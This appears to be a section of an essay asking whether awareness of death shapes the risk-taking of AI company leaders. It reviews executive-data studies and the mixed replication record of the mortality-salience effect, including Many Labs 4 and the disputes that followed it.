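The executives in Yim's data had no reason to think that a deal would save their lives, so her results provide a baseline and don't contradict Bostrom's. An AI leader who took more risks at 65 than at 45 would be going against the usual trend, which would need a special explanation. Son, who keeps raising his bets on superintelligence in his late sixties, may be such a case, though he talks about his destiny and unfinished work, not about living longer. Most leaders of frontier developers are still too young for this comparison.

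### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Chen and colleagues based their explanation partly on psychology experiments in which a reminder of death made people more generous or more loyal to their own group. Psychologists call this the mortality-salience effect. Terror management theory attributes it to people defending themselves against the thought of dying by clinging to values that will outlast them. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had imagined their own deaths preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to a critic of the country more strongly than those who had imagined watching television.

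In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people and did not find the effect. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped to design, and the rest worked out their own from the published article, but neither group found it. The final estimate was a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.17, so any real effect in these conditions was probably very small.

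In 2020, three defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski (a co-author of the original study), pointed out that the project's own plan called for at least 40 people in each condition and that some laboratories had recruited fewer. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect. Their complaint was reasonable, because researchers publish a plan in advance so that nobody can choose the analysis after seeing the results.

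Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then tried 45 ways of deciding whom to include, including those chosen by both sides. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, so the defenders' result looks like a product of one particular selection. However, Klein and colleagues did not rule out the effect. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 American election, when feelings about patriotism were unusual, and at least one of the original researchers had said he wouldn't run the study then.

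Other replications had mixed results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* did not reproduce the effects of reminding people of death in experiments with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. The experiments also looked for changes in helpfulness towards others, the outcome closest to what Chen and colleagues measured. But Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and did reproduce a more basic finding about how readily thoughts of death come to mind. Reminders may make people think about death without changing what they value.

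These failures cast more doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation than on the company data. Writing a few sentences in a psychology laboratory about one's own death is a milder experience than losing a colleague of many years. Companies may really have changed after directors died, for reasons that psychologists don't yet understand.

The company studies therefore support the idea that a chief executive's personal experience of death can influence what a company does. They don't show that the hope of escaping death can do the same, because none of them measured that hope. After a colleague died, the surviving executives tended to treat their staff better and buy fewer companies, which is different from what critics of the AI industry accuse its leaders of doing.
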